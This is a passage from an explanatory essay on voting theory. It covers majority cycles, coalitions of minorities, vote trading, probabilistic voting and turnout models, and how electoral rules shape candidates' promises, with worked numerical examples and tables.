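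### From Downs to Miller

Downs called the basic strategy a "coalition of minorities" in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Each member is outnumbered on the issue they care about most, but together they are a majority. The political scientist Robert Dahl had given a similar example a year earlier. Miller's *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* (1977) credits Downs with seeing that if the issue-by-issue majority platform can lose an election, the opposition can defeat any platform the government commits to. Neither Dahl nor Downs said outright that a cycle must follow.

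Gordon Tullock then claimed almost the opposite in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), written with James Buchanan. He argued that cyclical majorities vanish if politicians routinely trade support. R. E. Park disproved this in 1967, in reply to a paper by James Coleman that had repeated the claim, but few people noticed. Several others rediscovered the result in the early 1970s, including Peter Bernholz, who proved it for two yes-or-no issues in 1973, and later Thomas Schwartz. Miller's proof covers any number of issues and extends to issues with more than two positions.

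In *On division of the question*, the statistician Joseph Kadane (1972), working on committee procedure, proved that the issue-by-issue majority platform is either the Condorcet winner or part of a cycle whose members beat everything outside it. That platform can still be a bad one. One of Kadane's examples has three voters and three measures, each of which takes a dollar from a different voter and gives 30 cents to each of the other two. Every measure passes by 2 to 1, but if all three pass, each voter pays a dollar and receives 60 cents, so everyone ends up 40 cents worse off. Bundling helps here, because a candidate who promises to reject all three measures would unanimously beat one who promises to pass them. But there is still a cycle, since a candidate who promises to pass just one measure would beat the candidate who rejects all three.

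Kadane also studied a rule that can stop the cycle by requiring a committee to vote separately on each change in an amendment. Under this rule, the issue-by-issue majority platform defeats every amendment, because nobody can put several minority positions to a single vote. Elections have no such rule, so a challenger can change as many positions as they like, and voters must accept or reject the whole platform.

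Bundling may have affected votes on state constitutions in the United States. Kadane looked at nine sets of revisions from 1967 to 1969. California, Maryland, New Mexico, New York and Rhode Island each put a single package to voters, and all five packages lost. Florida, Hawaii, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania split theirs into 37 parts, of which 35 passed. Kadane argued that most voters wanted reform but a few strongly opposed each article, and a single package allowed these opponents to combine. The results fit a coalition of minorities, but nine cases are too few to rule out other explanations. For example, the states that split their packages may have proposed less controversial reforms.

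### Ways out of the theorem

Preferences may not be separable. A rail line and the buses that feed it might each be useless without the other, so every voter would most like to have both but would rather have neither than just one. Both together are then the Condorcet winner, although either would lose on its own. A bundle of concessions could win for a similar reason. Suppose each voter in the three-project example gains more than 2 extra from a settlement that gives something to every faction, perhaps because it lowers the risk of violence. All three projects together are then worth more than 3 to everyone. The full bundle beats any two projects by 3 to 0 and still beats one project or none, so it is the Condorcet winner. The candidate would have to show that voters value an inclusive deal this much.

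The positions on different issues may also be logically linked. Majorities might want lower taxes, more spending and no extra borrowing, but no budget can provide all three. The proof above then fails, because switching one position to the majority side may produce an impossible platform. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2014), in *The Condorcet set*, study the consistent platforms that cannot side with the majority on any further issue without abandoning it on another. These are exactly the platforms that a series of majority votes can produce when earlier decisions limit later ones. In the budget example, voters get whichever two of the three policies are voted on first.

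A cycle among possible platforms also matters less if few candidates stand. Suppose the only candidates promise all three projects, A's project alone, or nothing. The candidate who promises all three beats both of the others, so any Condorcet method elects them. If another candidate enters and promises A's and B's projects, there is no Condorcet winner. The Condorcet winner on an actual ballot is therefore only the majority's favourite among the candidates who stood, and the frequency of cycles on real ballots can't show whether someone who didn't stand had a better bundle.

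Finally, suppose voters make random mistakes, as Alipour and Goyal assume, and make fewer when more is at stake. If the accuracy parameter β is 0.2, about 60 per cent of A and B would vote for a platform with just their two projects over one with all three, but only 27 per cent of C would. The two-project platform gets about 49 per cent in a large electorate and loses. The full bundle also beats platforms with one project or none. If β is 1, voters are more accurate, and the two-project platform wins with about 59 per cent. The full bundle is unbeaten only when votes depend enough on how much each faction stands to lose.

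### Permanent majorities and cross-cutting divisions

A large enough group can also prevent cycles by agreeing on everything. If 60 per cent of voters take the same side on every issue, the issue-by-issue majority platform gives them all they want, so they prefer it to every other platform and it is the Condorcet winner. If they also rank the remaining platforms in the same order, their ranking is the majority's ranking and contains no cycles. Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, calls such a group a permanent majority. Its candidate need not offer the other 40 per cent anything, however strongly they feel. The outcome is stable, but it can be the 60–40 policy from the previous section, which lowered total utility.

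Miller also worked out how much disagreement a coalition of minorities needs. Suppose each of two issues has a 60 per cent majority, and a challenger promises the minority side on both. Everyone in the minority on both issues votes for the challenger. Voters in the majority on one issue and the minority on the other support the challenger only if they care more about the issue on which they are outnumbered. The table applies Miller's formulas to different amounts of overlap between the two majorities.

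| Overlap between the majorities | In the majority on both | Split | In the minority on both | Share of split voters the challenger needs | Inequality of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60% | 0% | 40% | Cannot win | 0.48 |
| Partial | 46% | 28% | 26% | More than 86% | 0.37 |
| As expected if the issues are unrelated | 36% | 48% | 16% | More than 71% | 0.29 |
| As small as possible | 20% | 80% | 0% | More than 62.5% | 0.16 |

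Less overlap between the minorities makes a coalition of them easier to build, but the challenger always needs more than half of the split voters to care more about the issue they are losing. If the two issues are unrelated, the share needed rises with the size of the majorities, from about 60 per cent when each majority is 55 per cent to about 98 per cent when each is 70 per cent. If the majorities are a little larger than that, the challenger can't win at all.

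The last column shows how unequally satisfaction is distributed among voters under the issue-by-issue majority platform. Each voter's satisfaction is the share of the two issues on which they get their way, and inequality is the average distance from the mean. The mean is 0.6 in every row because 60 per cent of voters win on each issue, whatever the overlap. The overlap affects how many voters win on both issues. Cross-cutting divisions, in which opponents on one issue are allies on another, spread the wins more evenly.

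A candidate has the most reason to court several factions in these electorates, and for the same reason a rival has the best chance of taking them away. In *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983), Miller suggested that this may help keep a democracy stable, because people who lose today can hope to join tomorrow's majority and so have a reason to keep taking part. That is a reasonable argument for tolerating cycles, but it doesn't show that the winning platform has the most total support.

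### Policies that vary by degree

On many issues, such as how much to spend or how high to set a rate, a candidate can take any position along a range. With one such issue and single-peaked preferences, the median voter's position is the Condorcet winner, but with two such issues there is usually no Condorcet winner.

Suppose three voters' favourite combinations of two spending levels are (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 6), and each prefers policies closer to their favourite. The average of the three is (3, 2). It loses 2 to 1 to (3, 1), which is closer to the first two favourites. But (3, 1) loses to (2, 2), which is closer to the first and third. Every policy loses to some other policy, because no point lies on all three sides of the triangle formed by the favourites, and moving a policy directly towards a side it isn't on benefits both voters whose favourites are at the ends of that side.

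The economist Charles Plott found in 1967 how special an electorate must be to avoid this. Suppose there are five voters, one with a favourite in the centre and the others with favourites to the north, south, east and west. Any move away from the centre helps at most one voter from each opposite pair, and the central voter opposes it, so the centre wins by at least 3 to 2. Plott's symmetry condition essentially requires voters whose favourite isn't the winning position to pair off in exactly opposite directions. If the western voter's favourite shifts slightly to the north, a small move north and very slightly east helps the northern, eastern and western voters, and the centre loses. Real electorates will almost never be perfectly balanced, although a large one may come close.

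The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, even to one that every voter likes less than the starting point. This result applies when voters judge policies by distance in two or more dimensions and there is no Condorcet winner. McKelvey later extended it beyond simple distances. Nehring and colleagues call it a "chaos theorem", but they found that small inconsistencies do not have such extreme effects in some problems with linked yes-or-no issues, including the allocation of resources.

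McKelvey's result shows that a path of majority votes exists, but it doesn't predict that candidates will follow it. One platform covers another if it beats it directly and also beats everything that the other one beats. A candidate who wants to win has no reason to choose a covered platform, since the one that covers it does at least as well against every opponent. The remaining platforms form the uncovered set, which Miller introduced in 1980. McKelvey later proved that, when preferences depend on distance, this set lies within a limited area around the centre of the electorate. The area shrinks to a point if Plott's condition holds and is small if the voters are nearly balanced. Two vote-seeking candidates should then end up near the centre even without a Condorcet winner, and the cycles among central policies may make little difference to total utility.

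For projects that benefit particular factions, the uncovered set is much less helpful. In the original three-project example, the platform with all three projects covers the platform with none, so neither candidate should propose doing nothing. The other seven platforms are uncovered. If a project costs 3 instead of 2, doing nothing covers the platform with all three projects, and again seven platforms remain. In both cases the eliminated platform has the lowest total, but six others remain besides the best one.

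Suppose two candidates care only about winning and choose platforms without knowing each other's choice. Any fixed choice can be beaten, so in equilibrium each must be unpredictable, as in rock-paper-scissors. When a project costs 2, a candidate promises one project with probability 3/7, two with probability 3/7 and all three, the best platform, with probability 1/7. The winner's platform has an average total of about 1.7, a little over half the possible 3. When a project costs 3, the best platform is to promise no projects, which a candidate does with probability 1/7. A candidate promises one project with probability 3/7 and two with probability 3/7. The average total is then about −1.3, although promising no projects would have avoided any loss.

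### What happens when politicians trade votes

Legislators can also build a bundle by logrolling, which means trading votes for one another's bills. In *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (online at Econlib), Buchanan and Tullock call a candidate's mixed platform "implicit logrolling" because the candidate puts together a similar deal for voters who never trade directly. They also argue for trading, because a passionate opponent of a measure and a supporter who barely cares could both gain from a deal.

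Their main example comes from a 1959 article by Tullock. A township has 100 farmers, who share the cost of local roads through their taxes. Only four or five farmers use any one road, so they would reject every repair if they voted on each road separately. To get a road repaired, a farmer must therefore strike a bargain, agreeing to support repairs for enough others to make a majority of 51. The farmer weighs the benefit against the cost of the roads in this bargain but ignores the taxes that the other 49 will pay towards them. Those 49 have bargains of their own, and the farmer has to pay towards their roads too. The township therefore maintains its roads to a higher standard than the farmers would choose if they took the whole cost into account.

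Tullock argued that a coalition of 51 farmers could not permanently leave the other 49 with bad roads, because the 49 could always tempt two of its members away by promising them very good repairs. This is the three-project cycle on a larger scale. Buchanan and Tullock noted that trading could still improve matters if a minority cared intensely about the general standard of the roads.

William Riker and Steven Brams gave a more damaging example in 1973, in which trading votes leaves everybody worse off. There are three voters and six proposals. Each voter gains 3 from two of the proposals, gains 2 from two others and loses 4 from the remaining two. Without trading, all six pass and each voter nets 2. But any two voters can trade votes to defeat two proposals. Each trader gives up a gain of 2 on one proposal to avoid a loss of 4 on the other, and the third voter, who would have gained 3 from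 each, loses 6.

| Stage | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After voters 2 and 3 trade | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After voters 1 and 2 trade | −2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| After voters 1 and 3 trade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every trade helps the two people who make it. By the end, each voter has gained 2 twice and lost 6 once.

Riker and Brams allowed only trades between two voters. *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2018) allows groups of any size to exchange votes whenever all their members would be better off if voting took place immediately. Casella and Palfrey proved that, for separable preferences and any number of voters and issues, some sequence of trades always reaches a stable point, where no group wants to trade further. If there are no limits on who can trade, the result is also Pareto optimal. An outcome of zero for everyone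 is not stable under these rules, because all three voters would agree to reverse their trades.

An efficient result can still be far below the highest total. After their first trade in the example, voters 2 and 3 could trade again with each other instead of with voter 1. They would then get 5 each and voter 1 would get −8. This outcome is stable, as Casella and Macé point out, but its total is only 2, compared with 6 before any trading. Trading also may not lead to a Condorcet winner when there is one. Casella and Palfrey proved that it does with three voters or two issues, but not in general.

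This does not contradict the theorem about cycles. Miller separates deals that a majority can impose from smaller trades that work only if everyone else keeps voting as before. A winning platform needs a majority behind it, so if a candidate beats the platform that takes the majority position on every issue, there must be a cycle. A few legislators can trade votes and change close results even when there is no such cycle. Casella and Palfrey's stable points therefore show that trading can end, but they don't show that a candidate can find an unbeatable bundle.

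In a laboratory experiment by Casella and Palfrey, more than two thirds of the vote allocations at which trading stopped were stable. On average, participants acquired and gave away votes on the proposals where the theory predicted they would. But a large share of the trades had no effect on anyone's payoff. People collected votes on the proposals they cared about even when the extra votes changed nothing, perhaps as insurance against later trades. When Casella and Palfrey modelled traders who anticipate the whole sequence of trades, trading was no longer guaranteed to reach a stable point.

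A bundle may be more likely to hold together when legislators deal with each other repeatedly. Carrubba and Volden modelled legislators who vote on each other's projects again and again. If they are patient enough, they can all support projects that make everyone better off, because anyone who defects will lose support later. Fischbacher and Schudy tested in the laboratory whether trust and reciprocity could also sustain cooperation, and found that they did so only partially. Participants approved early proposals in a sequence more often than later ones, which someone who controlled the order could exploit.

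Whoever decides what goes into each bill can also use bundling against the voters. Câmara and Eguia consider three voters who each gain 3 from their own project and lose 2 from each of the others. A single bill with all three projects would leave everyone 1 worse off, so all three would vote against it. But suppose the agenda setter splits each project in half and writes three bills, each combining halves of two different projects. In each bill, two voters gain 0.5 and the third loses 2, so every bill passes by 2 to 1. Together, the bills enact all three projects in full and leave everyone 1 worse off.

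Casella and Macé conclude from theory and experiments that neither trading votes nor buying and selling them reliably improves on ordinary majority voting. Improvements are possible only under restrictive assumptions. They found better prospects in systems that give each voter a budget of votes to divide among several decisions, so that people can put more votes on what matters most to them without making deals that harm others.

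## Checking whether votes respond to strength of feeling

In most of the vote counts so far, a voter who stands to lose 3 has no more influence than one who stands to gain 1. Strength of feeling can still affect an election if people with more at stake are more likely to switch candidates for a better offer, or more likely to turn out. Economists have modeled both possibilities, and in some of these models, candidates who care only about votes promise the policy with the highest total utility. This is the best theoretical support for the argument's last step.

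### How vote-seekers come to maximise total utility

In a probabilistic voting model, candidates can't predict each vote with certainty, but they know that the more a voter gains from a candidate's platform, the more likely the voter is to back that candidate. Duggan (2004), in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, surveys these models. In a common version, each voter is biased towards one candidate for reasons other than the platforms, such as the candidates' personalities. The candidates can't observe this bias, and the voter backs the other candidate only if that candidate's platform is better for the voter by more than the bias. A slightly better platform therefore wins over only voters with a weak bias towards the rival, and a much better one also wins over voters with a stronger bias.

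Suppose each voter's chance of backing a candidate starts at 50 per cent and rises by 10 percentage points for each unit of utility that the candidate's platform offers over the rival's. One candidate promises the harmful 60–40 policy, under which 60 voters gain 1 and 40 lose 3, and the other promises no change. Each of the 60 backs the policy with probability 0.6 and each of the 40 with probability 0.2, so the candidate who promises it expects

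50 + 100(0.6 × 0.1 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 3) = 44

votes out of 100 and should expect to lose. With the milder policy, under which the 40 lose only 1.2 each, the candidate expects 51.2 votes and should win.

To derive the general result, let candidate A promise x and candidate B promise y, and let s be the increase in probability per unit of utility.

1. Voter i backs A with probability 1/2 + s(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)).
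2. Adding this up over n voters, A expects n/2 + s(U(x) − U(y)) votes, where U is total utility.
3. A has no control over U(y), so A gets the most votes by choosing the platform with the highest U.
4. B expects the remaining votes, n/2 + s(U(y) − U(x)), and so does best with the same platform.

Both candidates promise it, and each expects half the votes.

This also eliminates majority cycles. In any pairing, the platform with more total utility now gets more expected votes, and a ranking by total utility can't contain a cycle. At 10 points per unit, a candidate offering the full bundle in the three-project example therefore beats even a rival who drops C's project, much as happened when voters made frequent random mistakes.

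The straight-line response makes the proof easy, but candidates converge under other responses too. In *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, Lindbeck and Weibull (1987) consider two parties that promise taxes and transfers to different groups. The last pound a party gives to each group must win it the same number of expected votes, because otherwise it could gain votes by moving money between groups. If the parties' promises differed, party A would be more generous to some group and party B to another, because both budgets balance. An extra pound is worth less to people who already have more, so A's last pound would win fewer votes than B's in the first group and more in the second. That can't happen if each party's last pound wins the same number of votes in every group, so the promises must be the same. If voters are also equally responsive, an extra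 pound is worth the same on average in every group, which is the condition for the highest total utility.

### Voters who respond more count for more

Suppose the 60 winners respond three times as strongly as the 40 losers, at 30 points per unit instead of 10. The candidate who promises the harmful policy now expects

50 + 100(0.6 × 0.3 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 3) = 56

votes and wins. In this case, it is enough for the majority to be more than twice as responsive as the minority. Candidates are really maximising a weighted total, Σ sᵢuᵢ(x), in which each voter's weight is that voter's responsiveness. The result is still efficient in the economist's sense, but it may be far from the highest unweighted total.

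Party loyalty is one source of unequal weights. Lindbeck and Weibull show that when groups differ only in their party leanings, both parties favour the groups with the weakest leanings, the swing voters. Suppose three groups of equal size share a budget of 100 per person, and each voter's utility is the logarithm of what he or she receives. One group is evenly split between the parties. The other two lean to opposite parties, and 88 per cent of each would back their usual party if the platforms were identical. Under a response curve that Lindbeck and Weibull use as an example, both parties promise about 163 to each member of the evenly split group and about 68 to everyone else, although equal shares of 100 would give the highest total utility. Even their own party promises the loyal groups less, because neither party can gain many votes by offering them more.

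If poorer voters lean to one party and richer voters to the other, the parties compete for the middle. In Lindbeck and Weibull's model, middle-income earners with equally strong tastes for consumption can then end up with the highest net incomes. This is an extreme form of Director's law, the claim that redistribution mainly benefits the middle class.

One can also make the theorem true by definition. *A Theory of Voting in Large Elections* (McKelvey and Patty, 1999) points out that each person's weight in its total depends on how the model scales utilities. If a "unit of utility" means whatever makes a voter 10 percentage points more likely to switch, all voters are equally responsive, and candidates maximise the total in those units. Duggan sees no special moral basis for comparing voters this way. A defender of the argument has to show that people who switch equally readily also gain equally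 by some independent measure, such as income or health.

### Different responses, different totals

Even when voters are equally responsive, what candidates maximise depends on what voters respond to. Hinich challenged the median voter result in *Equilibrium in spatial voting* (1977). If each voter's loss grows with the square of a policy's distance from their favourite position, vote-seeking candidates converge on the mean of those positions. In the earlier tax example with five voters, they would promise the mean, 4 per cent, instead of the median, 3 per cent. In *Probabilistic Voting and the Importance of Centrist Ideologies in Democratic Elections* (1984), Enelow and Hinich allow people to abstain because they dislike both candidates or see little difference between them. The best position for both candidates is then a weighted mean.

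Coughlin and Nitzan, in *Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima* (1981), found that candidates maximise the product of utilities instead of the sum when voters respond to ratios, so that voter i backs A with probability uᵢ(x) ÷ (uᵢ(x) + uᵢ(y)). A rise in utility from 1 to 2 then matters as much to a voter as a rise from 4 to 8. Duggan explains that this is the earlier theorem with logarithms of utility in place of utility, because the sum of the logarithms is highest where the product is highest.

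The table shows how many votes out of 100 a candidate expects from promising each of the two 60–40 policies against a rival who promises no change. As before, everyone starts with a utility of 4.

| How voters respond | Losers lose 3 each | Losers lose 1.2 each |
|---|---|---|
| They always choose the better platform | 60 | 60 |
| 10 points per unit | 44 | 51.2 |
| 30 points per unit for winners, 10 for losers | 56 | 63.2 |
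| To the ratio of utilities | 41.3 | 49.8 |
| 40 points per unit, up to certainty | 54 | 54.8 |

The milder policy raises total utility but lowers the product of voters' utilities, and it narrowly loses when voters respond to ratios. Evidence that votes respond to strength of feeling therefore doesn't show that they respond in the way that maximises total utility.

### When the result breaks down

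In the last row of the table, everyone is equally responsive, but the harmful policy wins. At 40 points per unit, a voter who would lose 1.25 is already certain to vote against it, so a loss of 3 has no further effect. The theorem therefore needs voters whose choices remain uncertain even when they have a lot at stake. Duggan's version ensures this by assuming that a voter's bias might outweigh any possible difference between the platforms.

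Duggan also stresses that the theorem only shows where an equilibrium (a pair of platforms from which neither candidate can gain by moving alone) must be if one exists. One does exist if, for instance, voters' biases are spread evenly over a wide enough range, but not if voters almost always follow their policy preferences. In that case candidates have to be unpredictable, and when there is only one issue they nearly always choose positions close to the median. Cycles also return in Lindbeck and Weibull's model if parties know exactly how everyone will vote and nobody has a party bias, since either party can then outbid the other by taking a little money from one voter and sharing it among the rest.

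McKelvey and Patty avoid this difficulty in large electorates. In their model, voters take into account how unlikely a single vote is to decide the result, so policy matters little to each of them compared with random personal reasons for liking a candidate. Together, though, their weak responses to policy are enough to make the platform with the highest total utility an equilibrium, with any number of candidates. With two candidates, it is the only equilibrium. The proof doesn't show how large the electorate must be, and it assumes that the random reasons favour no candidate on average, which excludes party loyalty.

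What candidates are uncertain about also matters. They might not know which policies voters favour, while voters care only about policy. Each voter then picks the better platform, however small or large the difference. Duggan shows that on a single issue, vote-seeking candidates then again choose a median, this time of all the positions that voters might turn out to favour. Intensity affects votes in these models only because voters weigh policy against something else.

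Candidates may also care more about winning than about how many votes they get. Duggan gives an example with three voters in which a small move away from the platform with the highest total utility lowers one voter's utility by twice as much as it raises each of the others'. Suppose the move lowers the first voter's probability of supporting the candidate from 0.5 to 0.3 and raises the other two probabilities from 0.5 to 0.6. The candidate still expects 1.5 votes, but the chance of getting at least two rises from 50 to 50.4 per cent. The candidate gains this small advantage by helping a majority slightly while hurting one voter more. Duggan gives fairly mild conditions under which small moves like this don't improve the candidate's chance of winning, but a larger move might.

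Whether candidates seek votes or victory matters more when voters have loyalties. Patty (1999), in *Equilibrium Equivalence with J Candidates and N Voters*, compares candidates who maximise their expected votes with candidates who maximise their chance of winning. If every voter is equally likely to choose each candidate, the same platforms are stable against small changes under both aims. But an equilibrium for vote-maximisers is almost never an equilibrium for candidates who maximise their chance of winning if some voters lean towards one candidate.

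Candidates with policy goals of their own have a reason not to converge. In one of Duggan's examples, two candidates' favourite policies are 0 and 1, and the median voter's favourite is equally likely to be anywhere in between. The candidates promise 1/4 and 3/4, each giving up some chance of winning for a policy they prefer. In *Policy convergence in a two-candidate probabilistic voting model*, Zakharov and Sorokin (2014) find that candidates choose identical platforms only when one candidate's gain is always the other's loss, or when voters' responses take one of a small set of forms.

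### Parties that gain by moving apart

Even identical parties with no policy goals may prefer to offer different platforms. Bonomi's *Divide and Diverge* (2026) models parties that get diminishing returns from power. For example, a party might fill the first posts it wins with its most valued members, so half the power gives it more than half the benefit of full power. After the parties announce their platforms, a scandal or economic news moves all voters towards one party.

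Suppose two equally large groups want policies of 0 and 1, and their losses grow with the square of the policy's distance from the one they want. A party values winning all the votes at 1, half of them at 0.7 and none at 0, and the popularity shock is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. If both parties promise 0.5, the shock decides every vote, so each party gets everything or nothing and its average payoff is 0.5. In Bonomi's equilibrium they promise 0.3 and 0.7. Each party then has a 40 per cent chance of winning only its own group, and its average payoff is 0.58. A party that moved to 0.5 alone would raise its expected share of the vote from 50 to 52 per cent but lower its average payoff to 0.56. The voters' total loss from policy in this equilibrium is 16 per cent higher than if both parties promised 0.5.

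Parties in this model also gain when voters become more divided. If the other party's supporters become more extreme, that party follows them and becomes less attractive to everyone else. With several issues, both parties do best when the divisions line up, so that people who disagree on one issue also disagree on the rest. This is the opposite of the cross-cutting divisions that make factions worth courting. Bonomi concludes that parties have a reason to talk about divisive issues more than about policies that would help everyone.

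The effect is weaker where winning narrowly brings much more power than losing narrowly. As that gap in power grows, both platforms move towards the median, and in the limit they meet there. Bonomi's result is therefore a bigger problem for parties that share power in a legislature than for candidates for a single office. But moving to the median raises total utility only if the median is close enough to the policy with the highest total.

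### Turnout as a signal of intensity

People can also express intensity by deciding whether to vote. Manski mentions a conjecture by Ely that, when voting is voluntary, turnout depends on how strongly people feel and so tends to produce the choice with the highest total utility. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, prove a version of this for two fixed candidates. Their citizens vote if the benefit of getting their way, multiplied by the chance that one vote decides the election, is greater than the cost of voting. If those costs are spread evenly from zero upwards, then

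votes for A ÷ votes for B = (total stake of A's supporters ÷ total stake of B's supporters) × (chance that a vote for A is decisive ÷ chance that a vote for B is decisive).

An extra vote is more likely to be decisive for the side that is behind. Suppose A's supporters had more at stake in total but expected to cast no more votes than B's. The first ratio on the right would be greater than 1 and the second at least 1, so A's supporters would cast more votes, contradicting the assumption. The side with the larger total stake must therefore expect to win. For the harmful 60–40 policy, the opponents have 120 at stake and the supporters 60, so the opponents should outvote the supporters.

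Krishna and Morgan extend the result to other distributions of costs in large elections. A candidate supported by only 10 per cent of the population should win if those supporters care more than nine times as much as everyone else. If voting is compulsory, the 90 per cent win however little they care. The result would also fail if the majority requirement changed. If A needs two thirds of the votes to win, the interests of B's supporters count four times as much as those of A's supporters.

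The proof assumes that the burden of voting is unrelated to which side people take or how much they care. If one side's supporters have longer journeys or less flexible jobs, their votes understate what they have at stake. Citizens in the model also vote only because they might decide the result. In a large electorate that chance is minute, so almost nobody would vote except people for whom voting is almost no burden. McKelvey and Patty note that a related model by Ledyard assumes nobody would vote if their vote couldn't matter, which rules out people who vote from duty or habit. If there are enough such people, the larger side wins even when the smaller side has more at stake.

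Ledyard (1984), in *The pure theory of large two-candidate elections*, let the candidates choose their platforms as well. Both promise the policy with the highest total utility, but identical platforms give people no reason to vote, so nobody does. Wolf and Meir (2026), in *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model*, change one assumption, so that voters ignore the chance of being decisive and compare the cost of voting with the difference between the platforms. Candidates then keep their platforms apart so that their supporters have a reason to turn out.

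For example, suppose voters' favourite positions and their voting costs are both spread evenly from 0 to 1. With platforms at 0.25 and 0.75, each candidate gets the votes of 18.75 per cent of the electorate. If the first candidate moves to 0.35, their share falls to 18 per cent, because they gain votes near the centre but lose more on the left, where supporters now see less difference between the platforms. Candidates who want to maximise their own vote therefore stay apart, and the winning policy is on average 25 per cent further from voters than the median would be. But the same move would cut the rival's share to 14 per cent, so a candidate who cares about the margin of victory would make it, and a rival with the same aim would also move towards the centre. Wolf and Meir find that candidates competing for the margin generally move closer together, though they may not when people also abstain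 because they dislike their own side's candidate. Turnout that responds to the stakes may therefore help or harm total utility, depending on what candidates maximise.

Krasa and Polborn (2009), in *Is mandatory voting better than voluntary voting?*, are also less optimistic about letting people decide for themselves whether to vote. In their model of costly voting, policies that raise turnout are nearly always efficient if the electorate is large enough. Low turnout therefore doesn't by itself show that indifferent people have sensibly left the decision to those who care.

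### What voters and candidates actually do

Experimental evidence on turnout goes against part of Krishna and Morgan's mechanism. In their model, people with the same stake are more likely to vote if their side is behind. *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic* (2024) reports an experiment that found roughly the opposite. People in the majority voted more often than the theory predicted and people in the minority less often, which made the majority better off and the minority worse off than predicted. A minority could still win if its members cared enough, but discouragement would make that harder.

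Turnout also depends on things other than the stakes. Education and political information both increase it, and it is higher among people campaign workers have recently contacted and lower among people who have recently moved. If two groups would lose equally from a policy but one is better informed, candidates have more reason to listen to that group. This is the unequal weighting in the 56-vote example, and it probably works against poorer voters and those who move often.

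Studies of real elections fit the idea that people vote less when they see little difference between the candidates. Wolf and Meir cite research by Al Yussef on Dutch municipalities, where the vote was more polarised in places with lower turnout, as expected if centrists were more likely to stay at home. They also cite Dreyer and Bauer's study of eleven Western European countries from 1977 to 2016, which found that parties took more extreme positions as their electorates polarised, especially where turnout was low. But centrists might also abstain because they are less interested in politics, whatever they stand to gain or lose.

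The prediction that candidates converge fits the evidence less well. Wolf and Meir list several studies of the US House and Senate that found candidates and members well away from the median, and members of Congress tend to be more extreme than the people they represent. Adams, Merrill and Grofman fitted a model with abstention to surveys from five presidential elections between 1980 and 2000 and found that the main candidates had an electoral incentive to diverge in every one. The simplest model, in which both candidates promise the policy with the highest total utility, therefore describes these elections poorly. This divergence doesn't prove that voters ignore intensity, since candidates with policy goals would diverge even if voters responded to it.

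None of these findings measures how much more likely a voter is to switch when the stakes are three times as high. A direct test would compare people who had similar party leanings before a promise but stood to gain or lose different amounts from it, and check how many changed their vote or turned out. For the harmful 60–40 policy, the test would only need to show that the winners' response per unit of gain is less than twice the losers' response per unit of loss, as long as voters stay open to persuasion.

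## Checking whether favours to a bare majority beat benefits for all

A candidate with money to hand out can spread it evenly or concentrate it on the voters needed to win. Suppose five voters have £100 to divide, and each backs whichever candidate promises them more. An equal split gives everyone £20. A rival can promise three voters £33 each and the other two nothing, and win by 3 to 2. Another rival can then promise nothing to one of those three, £34 each to the other two and £16 each to the two who had nothing, and win by 4 to 1. Every division can be beaten, because a candidate can always take everything from one voter who has something and share it among the rest. Majority voting therefore cycles over divisions of money, as it did over projects.

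If a pound is worth the same to everyone, all these divisions have the same total utility, and the election only decides who gets the money. The election can also affect the total if the money could buy something worth more to the voters than it costs, or if some voters need it more than others.

### Unequal promises to identical voters

In *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems*, the economist Roger Myerson (1993) worked out what candidates do when every division of benefits can be beaten by another. He assumes that all voters are alike and support whoever offers them most. Each candidate chooses how unequal to make the promises without seeing the other candidates' promises. Promises can't be negative and must average a fixed sum, here £100 per voter. Chance then decides which voters get the large promises.

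When there are two candidates, both spread their promises evenly between £0 and £200. Against such an opponent, a promise of £x wins a voter with probability x/200, up to 1. Promises average £100, so no distribution of the money can win more than 100/200, or half, of the votes. Promising everyone £100 would also win half, but an opponent who expected it could promise £101 to 99 per cent of voters and nothing to the rest.

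In this equilibrium, candidates promise a quarter of the voters less than £50 and another quarter more than £150, although nothing distinguishes these voters, and so create favoured groups where there were no factions. According to *A Theory of Non Democratic Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, the voting literature is split on whether competition leads politicians to treat similar citizens unequally. Much depends on how voters respond to promises. In Myerson's model an extra penny can win a vote, whereas in probabilistic voting models it only makes the vote slightly more likely, so candidates gain less from outbidding each other for particular people.

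### How more candidates change the promises

Under plurality with K candidates, a candidate wins a voter only by promising that voter more than each of the K − 1 rivals does. In equilibrium, each candidate promises less than £x to a share (x/100K)^(1/(K − 1)) of voters. The chance that a promise of £x beats every rival's is then x/100K, so once again a candidate's vote depends only on the average promise. The table shows how unequal the promises become.

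| Candidates under plurality | Highest promise | Promise to the median voter | Voters promised less than £50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £200 | £100 | 25% |
| 3 | £300 | £75 | 41% |
| 5 | £500 | £31 | 56% |
| 10 | £1,000 | £2 | 72% |

The Borda count doesn't have this effect, because a promise earns points even if it beats only some of the others. Promises spread evenly between £0 and £200 remain an equilibrium however many candidates stand.

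Myerson (1999) makes the same comparison in a later lecture, *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, using a threshold devised by the political scientist Gary Cox: the largest group of voters that all the candidates can safely ignore. Suppose there are five candidates under plurality, and four of them promise what 79 per cent of voters want. If those voters divide evenly, each of the four gets just under 20 per cent, and the fifth can win by promising what the other 21 per cent want. With K candidates, the threshold under plurality is 1/K. Under the Borda count and approval voting it is one half, whatever the number of candidates, so a candidate can't win by appealing only to a minority that the others have ignored.

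The comparison assumes that voters take all the candidates equally seriously. Under plurality, voters often abandon candidates who seem unlikely to win, which tends to leave two serious contenders (Duverger's law). With two candidates, the threshold is one half under plurality as well. The danger that candidates will favour narrow groups is greater where many stay in contention. Myerson's example is Brazil's legislative elections, in which candidates of the same party compete for a single vote from each supporter. Barry Ames found that these candidates build narrow, separate bases of support, as expected when the threshold is low.

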